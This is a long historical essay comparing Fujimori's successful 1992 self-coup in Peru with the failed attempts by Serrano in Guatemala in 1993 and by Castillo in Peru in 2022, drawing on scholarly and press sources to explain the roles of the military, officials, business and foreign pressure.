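# Two failed presidential self-coups: Guatemala in 1993 and Peru in 2022

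## What a self-coup is, and how Fujimori's succeeded in 1992

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is an illegal attempt by a sitting head of government to keep or expand power by shutting down or disabling another branch of government, most often the legislature. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru began the best-known one on 5 April 1992. He closed Congress, purged the courts and governed for another eight years. Two later presidents tried something similar and failed. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala announced in May 1993 that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree, and Pedro Castillo of Peru did the same in December 2022. Serrano lost office after a week and Castillo within hours, after soldiers, police and officials declined to carry out or recognise their orders.

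Fujimori was not the first president to carry out a self-coup. *The Permanent Coup* (2005), a study of his rule, notes that within hours of his coup Ecuadorians pointed to their own former president José María Velasco Ibarra, who had shut down congress and governed by decree in 1970.

Political scientists distinguish a self-coup from similar events by who starts it, whom it targets and whether it breaks the law. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, compare it with a military coup, which is just as organised, illegal and coercive, but is started by soldiers or other insiders and targets the chief executive. The president starts a self-coup, though soldiers may enforce it. In a legislative coup, Congress removes a president while getting round the normal procedure for removal, for instance by rushing the trial or leaving no time to prepare a defence. Pion-Berlin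 and colleagues admit that it is a judgement call how many such violations turn an impeachment into a coup.

Executive aggrandizement is the hardest of these related concepts to distinguish from a self-coup. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term for elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power one at a time and through legal channels, such as referendums, new constitutions or votes in a friendly legislature. One of Bermeo's examples is Turkey, where voters approved constitutional changes in 2010 that let the president name fourteen of the Constitutional Court's seventeen judges. Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, instead treat the self-coup as the most extreme form of aggrandizement. But they note that a self-coup is indisputably unconstitutional, whereas opponents find it much harder to reject the gradual method on constitutional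 grounds. An official who receives an order under a self-coup therefore has a legal reason to refuse it.

### Why a president needs accomplices

When a president dissolves Congress without the authority to do so, legislators are not obliged to go home, nor judges to stop hearing cases. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say that presidents need co-conspirators because, unlike an army that wants to bring down a government, they may have no means of coercion. As possible co-conspirators, the researchers list the armed forces and other security services, party leaders, legislators, judges and civilian groups.

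To carry out a self-coup, someone has to lock the legislative chamber and stop its members from meeting there. Someone has to detain the people who would lead the resistance and keep their appeals off the radio. Ministers and civil servants have to keep signing papers, paying salaries and filling posts as if the new decrees were law. Anyone given these tasks can refuse to cooperate, by open defiance, by resigning or by doing nothing.

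In *Latin-American Autogolpes*, Cameron (1998) compared Fujimori with Serrano and found that their self-coups began similarly. Both presidents were outsiders who ruled in a personal and dictatorial style and ran into opposition. Pion-Berlin and colleagues draw on Cameron's research for the immediate triggers. Fujimori wanted Congress to approve decrees that gave him extraordinary powers against terrorism, and Congress resisted. Serrano was under investigation for corruption and feared calls for impeachment.

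Cameron's later account with Jaramillo weakens the contrast between a blocked programme in Peru and personal danger in Guatemala. Cameron and Jaramillo write that Fujimori had authorised a massacre in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima, a few months before closing Congress, and so knew he was in legal jeopardy even though most Peruvians did not. In their view, he broke the constitutional order partly to secure impunity for himself and his allies in the army. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights observed in *The Situation Since April 5, 1992* that committees of Congress had been helping to bring human rights violations to light, which fits that view.

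In a more general account that Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, the political scientist Gretchen Helmke argues that self-coups are more likely when the stakes are high and a president with a minority in the legislature cannot reach a deal, or wrongly believes that none is possible. The president also weighs the risk of punishment, since courts can strike the move down and legislatures can impeach. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that this account leaves out the army. A vote to remove the president has little effect if soldiers ignore it, which is more or less what happened in Peru in 1992.

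### Peru, 5 April 1992

Fujimori won the presidency in June 1990 with 62 percent of the valid vote in a run-off against the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa. But his party, Cambio 90, held only 14 of the 60 elected seats in the Senate and 32 of the 180 in the Chamber of Deputies. The economy was in ruins, and the state had been fighting Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, since 1980. By 1992 the violence on both sides had claimed at least 26,000 victims, according to Human Rights Watch's *Peru*.

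The quarrel between Fujimori and Congress reached a crisis over his decrees. In June 1991 Congress gave him the power to legislate for 150 days on pacification, employment and private investment. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994), he issued a large number of decrees just before that power expired in November. Some gave the military greater powers and put armed peasant patrols under its command in the emergency zones. Congress had thirty days to accept, change or reject the decrees, and by 4 December it had passed a bill that repealed or modified some of them.

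Fujimori presented this as obstruction, but Kenney (2024), in *Why the Self-Coup?*, concludes that the conflict led both branches to exceed their constitutional limits. Kenney also finds that a rational president in Fujimori's position could have foreseen as early as 1990 that he would want to dissolve the lower house, and that the constitution's mechanism for doing so was useless to him. The evidence does not settle whether Fujimori planned the coup from the start.

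On the evening of Sunday 5 April, Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the judiciary. Decree Law 25418 formalised the dissolution and transferred Congress's functions to the government, which would legislate by decree. The 1979 constitution set out a procedure for dissolving the Chamber of Deputies, which Fujimori did not follow, and prohibited dissolving the Senate.

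The armed forces and police backed Fujimori at once, Palmer wrote in *Perú 1992*, a paper from May of that year. Troops closed the Legislative Palace and kept members of Congress out of their offices. Other troops, supported by tanks, occupied the Palace of Justice. The heads of both chambers spent fifteen days under house arrest. Human Rights Watch counted 21 journalists whom the authorities held incommunicado for several days. Army officers sat in television studios on the pretext of protecting the stations. The radio station Antena 1 went off the air after broadcasting a call for civil disobedience.

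Fujimori also had to disable the courts, because a working court could have ordered the prisoners' release. He removed thirteen Supreme Court justices and the eight members of the Tribunal of Constitutional Guarantees. On 23 April he dismissed another 130 judges and prosecutors and barred judges from challenging the decision. Meanwhile, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, security forces twice prevented Pilar Nores, the wife of former president Alan García, from filing a petition on his behalf.

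Civilians cooperated too. The prime minister and the agriculture minister resigned, but the rest of the cabinet stayed. *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup*, published in the Christian Science Monitor at the end of April, describes how María Herminia Drago, a widely respected lawyer, surprised fellow lawyers by accepting the post of comptroller general, the country's chief watchdog. Drago replied that the country needed change and that people of conscience should lend their support. The newspaper considered this attitude typical of those who worked with the new administration.

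Congress fought back by constitutional means. A quorum of its members declared Fujimori removed and swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román, who had been abroad on 5 April. For a while, Peru had two claimants to the presidency. San Román had the better legal claim, but he had no soldiers, no ministries and, to judge by street polls, little public support. Fujimori was secure enough to let the deposed legislators meet. A decree in late April threatened them with prison if they tried to exercise their old functions, which Fujimori explained meant promulgating a law.

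### Public approval and foreign pressure

Two days after the announcement, the pollster Apoyo presented a survey taken in Lima in which 71 percent approved of dissolving Congress and 89 percent favoured restructuring the judiciary, according to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022). These figures deserve some caution because the poll covered only the capital and soldiers had occupied the newsrooms since Sunday night. But Mauceri, in *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, also cites polls showing approval of up to 75 percent, which he links to growing disenchantment with the traditional parties of right and left.

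Support for the coup then fell from 71.7 percent in April to 40.9 percent in June, according to figures collected by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada. But Fujimori remained popular. His approval rose by 11 points in the month after he closed Congress and peaked at 81 percent in September, when police captured the leader of Shining Path, according to Datum polls that Quigley cites in *Peru's President More Popular Than Ever After Shutting Congress*. In a poll in late April, 90 percent of respondents favoured a return to constitutional rule.

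Foreign governments were less forgiving. President George H. W. Bush telephoned to warn that Peru would put American aid at risk unless it returned to democracy. The foreign ministers of the Organization of American States (OAS) met on 13 April, called for the immediate restoration of democratic institutions and sent two missions to Lima. The pressure mattered because Peru badly needed foreign credit.

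Fujimori gave in on how to change the constitution. His plan of 21 April was for his cabinet to draft reforms and for voters to approve them in a plebiscite. On 18 May, at an OAS meeting in the Bahamas, he promised instead to hold elections for a constituent congress, which would write a new constitution and act as the legislature in the meantime.

According to Human Rights Watch, Fujimori alone set the date and rules for electing a new congress, and four of the largest parties boycotted the vote. New and very small parties had less than two months to collect 100,000 signatures. The new congress would have no authority to overturn anything the executive had done since 5 April. In the election of 22 November 1992, Fujimori's alliance won 44 of the 80 seats. The constitution that followed gave the executive broader powers and allowed a president one immediate re-election, and 52 percent of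 voters approved it in a 1993 referendum. Two years later, Fujimori won a second term with 64 percent of the vote. *The Permanent Coup* harshly criticizes the bargain in which foreign governments entrusted the restoration of democratic institutions to a leader who despised those institutions.

The self-coup succeeded, though Fujimori had to accept an elected legislature sooner than he intended. He stayed in office, the old Congress never sat again, and its replacement had a majority loyal to him. He ruled until November 2000, when he resigned from a hotel in Tokyo after a bribery scandal.

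### What an imitator would need

Three conditions may have been necessary for Fujimori's success: an army that was ready to act, a popular president and a legislature that few people would defend. All three were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone which of them he needed.

Fujimori appears to have arranged the army's support beforehand. This is partly an inference from the speed of events, since troops would not have occupied parliament, the courts and the newsrooms in a single night without instructions. The officers also had their own reasons to support him. The opposition in Congress had been stalling decrees meant to strengthen the armed forces, and some observers thought the military wanted to fight the insurgency without civilian control. A group of officers had drafted plans in the late 1980s to replace the civilian government. But some in the military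 disagreed, and in November 1992 General Jaime Salinas Sedó led a failed attempt to overthrow Fujimori. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones.

The role of popularity is harder to assess, because Fujimori gained some of his after the coup. Anyone planning it in March 1992 could not have counted on the 11 points Fujimori gained in April or the capture of an insurgent leader in September. Cameron and Jaramillo still argue that a president needs substantial popular support as well as the military to succeed.

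Fujimori had helped discredit Congress. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that Fujimori had run a cleverly orchestrated campaign against it for many months. The parties' record in the 1980s had given him plenty to criticize, and the war made many Peruvians see the suspension of Congress as a minor sacrifice. A president who tried the same thing in a calmer country might find it much harder to justify.

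In April 1993, Fujimori told the Los Angeles Times, in *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup*, that he would not be the one to call his coup an example, only that it had produced results for Peru. Serrano attempted his own in Guatemala the following month.

Serrano won Guatemala's presidency in a run-off in January 1991, but his party held only 18 of the 116 seats in Congress. By May 1993 he faced a corruption investigation that he feared would lead to his impeachment.

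Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, won Peru's presidency in June 2021 by about 44,000 votes. His party held 37 of the 130 seats in Congress. By 7 December 2022, prosecutors were investigating him for corruption, and Congress was due to vote that day, for the third time, on whether to declare the presidency vacant.

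## Guatemala, 25 May to 5 June 1993

Guatemala's army had been fighting left-wing guerrillas since 1960, and officers had run the country for much of that time before handing over to an elected president in 1986. The war continued under Serrano. On 8 May 1993, a round of peace talks in Mexico with the guerrillas, who had united as the URNG, broke up after twenty minutes.

Serrano was also losing control of Congress. *Guatemala*, Hernández-Pico's day-by-day account of the crisis, describes how a pact between the president's party and two others collapsed about a month before local elections on 9 May. Congress was due to vote on 25 May on privatising the state electricity company, and Serrano did not yet have a majority for it.

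Protests had been growing since March, according to Martínez's *The Coup All Knew Was Coming*, an article in the Central American magazine Envío. They began over electricity bills and transport fares. Secondary school students joined in April, when the government made them show identity cards to travel free. In mid-May a congressman's bodyguards shot and killed a 17-year-old protester. On 18 May students fought riot police for four hours at the entrance to San Carlos University, and the police retreated. State employees went on strike. On 24 May a group of citizens and politicians called the Civic Alliance alleged that Serrano had entered office bankrupt and become a multimillionaire, and asked the comptroller general to look into his finances.

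### The decree and the first refusals

At 7:15 the next morning, Serrano read out a decree on every radio and television station, sitting between Vice-President Gustavo Espina and the defence minister, General José Domingo García Samayoa. The decree, which he called the "Temporary Rules of Government", suspended more than forty articles of the constitution, dissolved Congress and gave Serrano its power to make laws. It also removed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court and let Serrano alone choose their replacements, according to Larios Hernández in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*. The attorney general and the human rights ombudsman were also to be removed.

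Serrano imposed censorship, suspended the rights to strike and protest, and asked the Supreme Electoral Tribunal to call elections within ninety days for an assembly that would write a new constitution. Amnesty International's *Guatemala* (1993) pointed out that the country was a party to two human rights treaties that limit what a government may suspend, even in wartime. Serrano predicted that other Latin American governments would soon take similar measures. He was following the example of Fujimori, who ridiculed the comparison.

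The ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, had made enemies in the army by investigating its abuses. Police surrounded his house at about six that morning, before the broadcast, and he escaped over the roof. The Roanoke Times (1993) carried a wire report that military police had taken him away, but by that night he was giving interviews from hiding. Channel 11 defied the censors and broadcast one, and the government cut its signal.

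Several ambassadors visited Serrano that morning and objected in particular to the suspension of the ombudsman's office. The printed decree that the government gave the press at ten o'clock no longer included the clause suspending the office. Hernández-Pico writes that the army had struck it out. Serrano later denied that he had ever suspended the office.

The Constitutional Court met the same morning, although Serrano had just dissolved it. García Laguardia, a judge on the court in 1993 and later its president, describes the events in *Justicia constitucional y defensa de la democracia* (2000). Nobody had brought a case, so the judges acted on their own initiative. In the afternoon they voided Serrano's decree and everything that followed from it. They ordered the government to publish the ruling in the official gazette, but it did not. The ruling had no immediate effect, but any official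 who received an order from Serrano could now cite a court judgment that the order was illegal.

The Supreme Electoral Tribunal refused on 26 May to call elections. Its president, Arturo Herbruger, 81, told Serrano that he would not call them until the constitution was fully back in force. Serrano then proposed a referendum, which Herbruger also rejected, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Guatemalans Struggle to Restore Democracy*. Fujimori had regained some legitimacy by holding an election for a constituent congress, but Serrano could not do the same without officials to run the vote.

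Early that day, hundreds of police in riot gear surrounded the newspapers' printing plants because censors had not yet checked the papers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy*. The daily Siglo Veintiuno had printed an edition with the headline "Serranazo", modelled on a nickname for Fujimori's coup. Police confiscated most copies, but a few people smuggled newspapers past the cordon under their clothes, and others photocopied them and passed them round.

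Others resisted in smaller ways. Members of the dissolved Congress met in threes in bars and hotels because the government had prohibited larger gatherings. When Serrano tried to swear in new Supreme Court judges, the court's employees blocked the entrance to the building. The police response was fairly mild by Guatemalan standards, which Hernández-Pico takes as a sign that the army was hesitating.

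### Business, foreign aid and the OAS

Judges, election officials and journalists could deny Serrano legal cover, but they could not remove him. The country's business leaders had more influence with the army. Earlier in 1993 CACIF, the umbrella organisation of business associations, had reportedly complained to Serrano in a letter that he might concede too much to the guerrillas. Two days into the crisis, The Christian Science Monitor still doubted that business leaders felt strongly enough to pressure him. But on 27 May leaders of the country's most powerful business organisation met Rigoberta Menchú, the indigenous activist who had won the 1992 Nobel Peace Prize.

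Businessmen were worried mainly about money. Guatemala had exported about $200 million in goods to the United States in 1992, and business organisations said that losing tariff-free access could eliminate 100,000 jobs. The currency also fell, and Martínez (1993), in *After the Honeymoon, What Then?*, puts the resulting capital losses at more than $25 million in thirteen days. Hernández-Pico suggests that businessmen also feared the army as a competitor, since officers could use political power to expand their own business interests.

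During the crisis, CACIF joined political parties, unions, universities and human rights groups in the Instancia Nacional de Consenso. An analyst quoted by Martínez said the Instancia included everyone from supporters of the former military ruler Efraín Ríos Montt to socialists. The grassroots organisations had two representatives, who by Martínez's account achieved little, while CACIF held the real power. Hernández-Pico gives the popular movements more credit, mainly for what they did in the streets in June.

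Reports of how much foreign aid Guatemala lost differ because some count all the aid under threat and others only what donors suspended. The State Department said on 26 May that the entire $67 million American programme was at risk. The next day Washington cut off cash transfers, military and police training, and any development or food aid that passed through the government, but aid through private groups continued, according to the Roanoke Times' *U.S. Suspends Aid to Guatemala* (1993). *Central America After Reaganism* gives a figure of about $50 million, which is therefore a better estimate of the suspension. The same essay says the European Community froze another $100 million. The Community acted the day after the United States, and Japan followed a few days later, according to the Center for Global Development's *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (2009).

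Very little of the American money went to the army, which had received about $270,000 for training in 1992. The United States had been withholding about $11 million in other military aid since 1990 because of human rights violations. The threat to trade was a greater danger to exporters, who could put pressure on the generals.

OAS secretary-general João Clemente Baena Soares arrived with a fact-finding mission on Saturday 29 May. By then Serrano was offering to lift his measures gradually, negotiate constitutional reforms with the parties and put them to a referendum. Opposition leaders refused. General García Samayoa had appeared beside Serrano during the broadcast. But after meeting the OAS mission, he publicly called for a return to constitutional rule, The Independent reported.

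### The army drops Serrano

Soldiers had played a visible but limited part until then. Martínez reports tanks at the university and on the roads out of the capital, and patrols that forcibly recruited more than a thousand young men from poor neighbourhoods. But there was no curfew and traffic moved almost normally. Hernández-Pico noticed that the police did most of the enforcing of the decree in the first days.

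On 31 May the Constitutional Court issued a second order. The constitution obliges other state bodies to help the courts enforce their rulings, so the court ordered the interior and defence ministers to see that the government published and obeyed the ruling of 25 May. García Samayoa now had conflicting instructions from the president and the court. The same day, de León Carpio and several people who had helped write the 1985 constitution denounced the coup outside the presidential residence, and Serrano's police did not arrest them.

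The judges had been meeting in secret because police had occupied their building. García Laguardia writes that the army used radio and television to invite them to a meeting at the National Palace. There they formally delivered the order to García Samayoa. He replied that the army had decided to comply, and that Serrano had chosen to leave office rather than restore the constitution.

The minister's announcement almost certainly came on Tuesday 1 June, although Larios Hernández dates it to 31 May. García Laguardia places the meeting on the day after the enforcement order. The Roanoke Times' *Guatemalan Army Removes President* (1993), a wire report published on 2 June, says the army ousted Serrano on Tuesday, and Amnesty International's *Further information on UA 172/93* (1993) also gives 1 June. The earlier date may come from confusing the announcement with the order.

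García Samayoa said Serrano had resigned. Serrano denied it, and Hernández-Pico agrees that the army abandoned him. *Guatemala president forced out of office* (Cormier, 1993) quotes an opposition deputy as saying that the minister had taken control "after strong talks with Serrano". Even the government's press office said an alliance of the army, opposition parties and business leaders had forced the president out.

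### Espina's attempt

Army commanders and business executives had agreed that Espina would be president for a few days while Congress reconvened, expelled its most corrupt members and chose a successor. García Samayoa announced that Espina had already offered to resign. On 2 June Espina called reporters to his home and told them that he was the new president and had never resigned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemala in Turmoil as Presidency Deal Unravels*. García Samayoa arrived at the house, described Espina's presidency as a "done deal" and said it had been a mistake to announce the resignation. "We were cheated," said Álvaro Arzú, an opposition politician who later became president.

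Espina needed Congress to swear him in, but most of the parties told their deputies to stay away. Only 44 of the 116 turned up that evening, according to Military Wiki, too few for a quorum. Few people had regretted Serrano's closure of Congress, and its members were still unpopular, but their absence kept Espina from taking office legally.

The Instancia called a demonstration for 3 June. Hernández-Pico estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 people came, including 3,000 indigenous people from the highlands who had a day's notice. Martínez writes that no march during the crisis drew more than a couple of thousand, so the size of the protest is uncertain. On 4 June state employees stopped work, and many private company employees went to their workplaces but did nothing. US Secretary of State Warren Christopher again threatened trade sanctions.

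García Samayoa supported Espina for two days. On 4 June the army reached an agreement with the Instancia and withdrew its support. The same day, the Constitutional Court ruled that Espina shared responsibility for the coup and that article 186 of the constitution therefore barred him from the presidency and the vice-presidency. The judges gave Congress 24 hours to choose a president. It is not clear whether the generals withdrew their support before the ruling or because of it.

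Congress met on 5 June while hundreds of spectators shouted insults at the deputies. The final candidates were de León Carpio and Herbruger, whom the army preferred. Both men had defied Serrano, but the officers apparently expected Herbruger, who was 81, to be easier to manage. De León Carpio led the first round but fell short of the 79 votes he needed. Martínez gives the result as 64 to 51, and Hernández-Pico as 61 to 54 with one abstention. Herbruger then withdrew. Hernández-Pico says he had learned that hard-line officers were campaigning for him. In the second round de León Carpio received 106 of the 115 votes, and he took the oath shortly before one in the morning.

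### Why the army turned

The army supported or tolerated Serrano for a week, then removed him. It supported his vice-president next, then withdrew that support. Writers who followed these events closely disagree about why.

Berrios (1998), a US Army captain, argues in the thesis *Civil-Military Relations and Democratization in Guatemala* that officers had come to see their role differently. In the late 1980s the defence minister, General Héctor Gramajo, introduced courses on human rights and on the military's place in a democracy. He also set up a centre where officers discussed national problems with businessmen, union leaders and academics. Berrios believes this is why most commanders and mid-level officers refused to support Serrano, and why senior officers pressed García Samayoa to drop him.

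Some independent evidence suggests that officers objected. During the crisis, an anonymous group called "The Ethical Officers" sent newspapers messages claiming that 90 percent of the officer corps opposed the coup, a figure nobody could check. An unnamed military analyst told Martínez that only a small group of senior officers had backed Serrano and that younger ones were organising against him. But the analyst said they opposed the coup because it had damaged the army's image and set back its campaign against the guerrillas by ten years. Berrios similarly says that officers feared the army would be blamed.

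Berrios makes a good case that many officers disagreed with their minister, but a weaker one that Gramajo's courses had made them democrats. His account of the crisis includes no testimony from an officer who took part. Much of his picture of the army's thinking comes from Caesar Sereseres, an American political scientist who also helped edit the thesis. García Samayoa's support for Espina on 2 June is also hard to reconcile with the army being committed to the constitution.

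Martínez offers a less flattering explanation, that Serrano had the idea and the army "bought" it because it had little to lose. The generals would benefit if he succeeded, and if he failed they would decide what came next. Martínez calls this the most credible analysis but names no source for it. It fits the army's light presence on the streets and how quickly the high command changed candidates. But a badly divided army, with each faction prevailing for a day or two, might have behaved in much the same way.

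Others think that the generals were in charge from the beginning. *The Coup Was Military, After All*, a Los Angeles Times commentary published before Espina fell, describes 25 May and 1 June as two stages of one military coup, meant to crush the civilian movement for demilitarisation. Its evidence comes mostly from 1 June, when bombs went off in two shopping centres, radio stations had to broadcast the army's version of events and Serrano was under military protection. This shows that the army controlled the capital on the day Serrano fell, but does not establish who planned his decree a week earlier.

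Hernández-Pico thinks the most probable explanation is that hard-line officers told Serrano the army would take power unless he restored order himself, but cites no witness to this ultimatum. The officers had reasons to want a coup. A judge had recently convicted a former member of the presidential staff of murdering the anthropologist Myrna Mack, and the case threatened to reach a general. The peace talks were also heading towards questions about past abuses. Diplomats told reporters on 25 May that Serrano seemed to be acting out of fear of an imminent military coup. This supports the idea that officers were pressing him, but he may also have acted on his own to get ahead of them.

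Pressure from business and foreign governments is easier to document. Human Rights Watch's *Guatemala* credits the American measures with moving businessmen and part of the military to oppose the coup. Berrios cites Villagrán de León's argument in *Thwarting the Guatemalan Coup* (1993) that Serrano failed because civil society, business and the officer corps all opposed him. Villagrán de León had been Guatemala's deputy foreign minister and its ambassador to the OAS. McCleary (1999) argues in *Dictating Democracy* that organised business and the military, which had been at odds in the mid-1980s, were united from 1993 onwards. The 1 June agreement between commanders and executives is a clear example of this cooperation.

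The dates also support this explanation. Within five days of the American suspension, García Samayoa had met the OAS, called for constitutional rule and removed the president. Yet sanctions alone had not brought down Fujimori, and Martínez writes that Serrano discounted them because he had seen them fail in Peru and Haiti. Sanctions probably worked better in Guatemala because they gave a reason to end the coup quickly to officers who already disliked it and generals who had risked little on it. This interpretation combines parts of Berrios's and Martínez's accounts. It remains unknown who first proposed the coup.

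### Serrano and the generals afterwards

Serrano flew to El Salvador in the early hours of 2 June and then obtained asylum in Panama. Espina went to Costa Rica. Guatemala's attorney general accused both of violating the constitution and of corruption. Costa Rica's president said he would not extradite Espina, while Panama's foreign minister promised only to consider a request to extradite Serrano.

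The new president removed García Samayoa almost at once. Human Rights Watch says the reason was the general's support for the coup. The Independent reported that De León Carpio told reporters the reason was not participation in a coup but "some confusing events that took place". His first choice of replacement, General Roberto Perussina, was a hardliner whom many also suspected of having been behind the coup. Three weeks later, on 28 June, De León Carpio retired Perussina and appointed General Mario Enríquez, a moderate who had represented the army in the peace talks. General Francisco Ortega Menaldo, the head of the presidential military staff, also lost his post and took a seat on the Inter-American Defense Board in Washington.

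## Peru, 7 December 2022 and the prosecution of Castillo

Under Article 134 of the constitution that Fujimori's allies wrote after his coup, a Peruvian president may dissolve Congress only if it has censured two cabinets or refused them a vote of confidence. An election for a new Congress must follow within four months. Congress can remove the president by declaring the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity". This vacancy vote, usually called impeachment in English, needed 87 of the 130 members in 2022. The constitution does not define moral incapacity. The Constitutional Tribunal, Peru's highest court on constitutional questions, describes it in *Sentencia 107/2026* (2026) as conduct plainly incompatible with the office or an abuse of power, and leaves the judgement largely to Congress.

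Both powers had been used recently. President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress in 2019, arguing that it had in effect refused confidence for a second time. The heads of the armed forces still recognised him, and the Tribunal later upheld the dissolution. A president with an arguable legal case could therefore close Congress and keep the military's support. Congress removed Vizcarra the following year.

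Castillo's case was much weaker. In November 2022 his prime minister, Aníbal Torres, twice asked for a vote of confidence over a law that restricted such votes, and Congress turned down both requests. Castillo later counted these as two refusals, but both requests came from the same cabinet, and article 134 requires refusals to two different cabinets. The Tribunal rejected his interpretation in May 2023. In his speech on 7 December, he complained that Congress had practically abolished the vote of confidence, but he did not say that he had met the condition. Even if he had met it, article 134 would not have allowed him to reorganise the courts or call a congress to write a new constitution.

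Castillo may not have needed to do anything to stay in office. A first attempt to remove him, in November 2021, won 46 votes, short of the 52 needed to open proceedings. A second, in March 2022, won 55. On 6 December 2022 his opponents probably still did not have the 87 votes needed to remove him, though nobody can know how members of Congress would have voted the next day if he had said nothing.

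### What was prepared beforehand

Daniel Barragán resigned as defence minister a few days before the speech, and Gustavo Bobbio, a retired general, replaced him. The army's commander, General Walter Córdova, submitted his resignation on 6 December, and the government accepted it the next morning. The timing does not prove that Castillo arranged either departure to prepare for a coup, though a president planning one would want allies in both posts. If he did, he left his new minister almost no time to win over the officers.

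On 6 December General Manuel Gómez de la Torre, the head of the Joint Command of the Armed Forces, called in the service commanders and warned them of a coming conflict. He told them that he was responsible and that there were no other orders. Castillo's lawyer, Benji Espinoza, spent six hours with the president that day and said afterwards that nobody had mentioned dissolving Congress.

The Supreme Court's *Recurso de Apelación N.° 51-2023/Suprema* (2023), a ruling on an early procedural challenge by Castillo, gives the most detailed timetable of 7 December. In it, the court set out the prosecutors' charges but did not decide whether they were true. The broadcast, the official statements and the vote are matters of public record, but the accounts of what people said in private that morning were still allegations.

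According to the prosecutors, Castillo met Prime Minister Betssy Chávez, Torres (by then an adviser) and others at the palace that morning. They allegedly agreed to dissolve Congress and use the armed forces to take control of other institutions, above all the justice system. The interior minister, Willy Huerta, arrived at about 10:30 after a WhatsApp message from Castillo. At 10:46 Chávez told ministers in the cabinet's group chat to come immediately. By about 11:20 she had arranged for a state television crew, which she led into the palace herself.

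### From the speech to the arrest

At about 11:40 Castillo read a statement live on state television. He said he was temporarily dissolving Congress and setting up an "exceptional emergency government" that would rule by decree. Peruvians would elect a new congress as soon as possible, and it would write a constitution within nine months. He imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. He also announced a reorganisation of the judiciary, the prosecution service, the Constitutional Tribunal and the National Board of Justice. Anyone with illegal weapons had 72 hours to hand them in. He promised to respect private property and said he was informing the OAS.

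The plan closely followed Fujimori's, but Castillo had no tanks in the streets. In his speech, he gave the armed forces only one task, to help the police fight crime, corruption and drug trafficking. Prosecutors argue that Castillo, as supreme commander, used the speech to order an armed uprising, but such an order is hard to find in the text.

Their account of a telephone call is more damaging. They say that after the speech Huerta called the head of the National Police, General Raúl Alfaro, and handed the phone to Castillo, who told Alfaro to close Congress, let nobody in and remove the people inside. Castillo also told him to "intervene" the attorney general, Patricia Benavides, which in Peruvian police usage generally means to detain. Benavides had accused Castillo of leading a criminal organisation. When Alfaro asked why, Castillo said Huerta would give him the details.

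Castillo allegedly also asked for police protection for his parents' house and for the homes of Chávez and Torres. The prosecutors take this as evidence that the two had planned the coup with him. It is weak evidence on its own, since a president might expect angry crowds outside the home of any close ally.

The police did not close Congress. Senior military and police officers met at the Joint Command's headquarters and decided not to support Castillo. In a joint statement, they cited article 134 and said that the armed forces and police would not comply with any act against the constitutional order.

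Civilians also deserted Castillo. The ministers of economy, foreign affairs, justice and labour resigned soon after the speech, as did Peru's ambassadors to the United Nations and the OAS. Espinoza stopped representing him. Chávez resigned too, but a court later convicted her of conspiring with Castillo. A minister's resignation that day therefore does not show that the minister had opposed the plan. Vice-President Dina Boluarte rejected the dissolution. The Constitutional Tribunal declared that nobody owed obedience to a usurping government and that the armed forces could restore the constitutional order.

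Congress brought its session forward, went straight to a vote and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Members who might have opposed his removal that morning had evidently changed their minds.

Castillo left the palace with his wife, two of his children and Torres at about 13:20, roughly when Congress was voting. The Mexican president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had agreed to give him asylum. On the way, a police officer from his escort told the driver to go to the Mexican embassy. At 13:35 the police general in charge of state security called the head of presidential security and passed on an order to detain Castillo. The officers in his car said they had to make a detour and headed for a police headquarters in central Lima. Police detained him nearby at about 13:42, two hours after he had started speaking. Castillo later said that he had only wanted to leave his family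 at the embassy and had not planned to leave Peru.

### Boluarte's succession and the protests

Boluarte took the oath at 15:54. Castillo's supporters, many of whom lived in rural areas and in the south, began protests across the country, demanding his release, her resignation and immediate elections. In an Institute of Peruvian Studies poll that month, 44 percent of respondents approved of his attempt to dissolve Congress and 53 percent disapproved. Most of the support came from rural and poorer Peruvians.

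On 11 December two people died near the southern city of Andahuaylas, where protesters had closed the airport and police reportedly fired from a helicopter. Boluarte offered to bring elections forward by two years, but this did not satisfy the protesters, and on 14 December she declared a national state of emergency. Human Rights Watch counted 49 protesters and bystanders killed by February 2023. Soldiers and police, who had refused to help Castillo close Congress, were willing to use lethal force under Boluarte. Congress removed her in another vacancy vote in October 2025.

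### Why the conviction was for conspiracy

Prosecutors charged Castillo with rebellion, abuse of authority and serious disturbance of public order, and asked for 34 years in prison. Article 346 of the criminal code defines a rebel as someone who "rises in arms" to change the form of government, depose the government or alter the constitutional order. Castillo argued that he had read out a document and never taken up arms, and that the courts were inventing a new offence by ignoring the phrase "rises in arms". The courts rejected this argument before trial.

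The trial judges were less sure that it was rebellion. On 12 September 2025 a majority of the Supreme Court panel told the parties that it might convict the defendants of conspiracy to rebel instead. Article 349 punishes anyone who joins a conspiracy of two or more people to commit rebellion. The offence does not require anyone to have taken up arms, and its maximum sentence is half that for rebellion.

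On 27 November 2025 the panel convicted Castillo of conspiracy to rebel and sentenced him to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days. The written judgment is dated 4 December. The court also banned him from public office for two years, Newsday reported. It sentenced Chávez to more than 11 years and Torres to 6 years and 8 months, according to Peru Reports' *Peru's Supreme Court sentences former President Pedro Castillo* (2025). The court ordered the three of them to pay the state 12 million soles, about $3.1 million.

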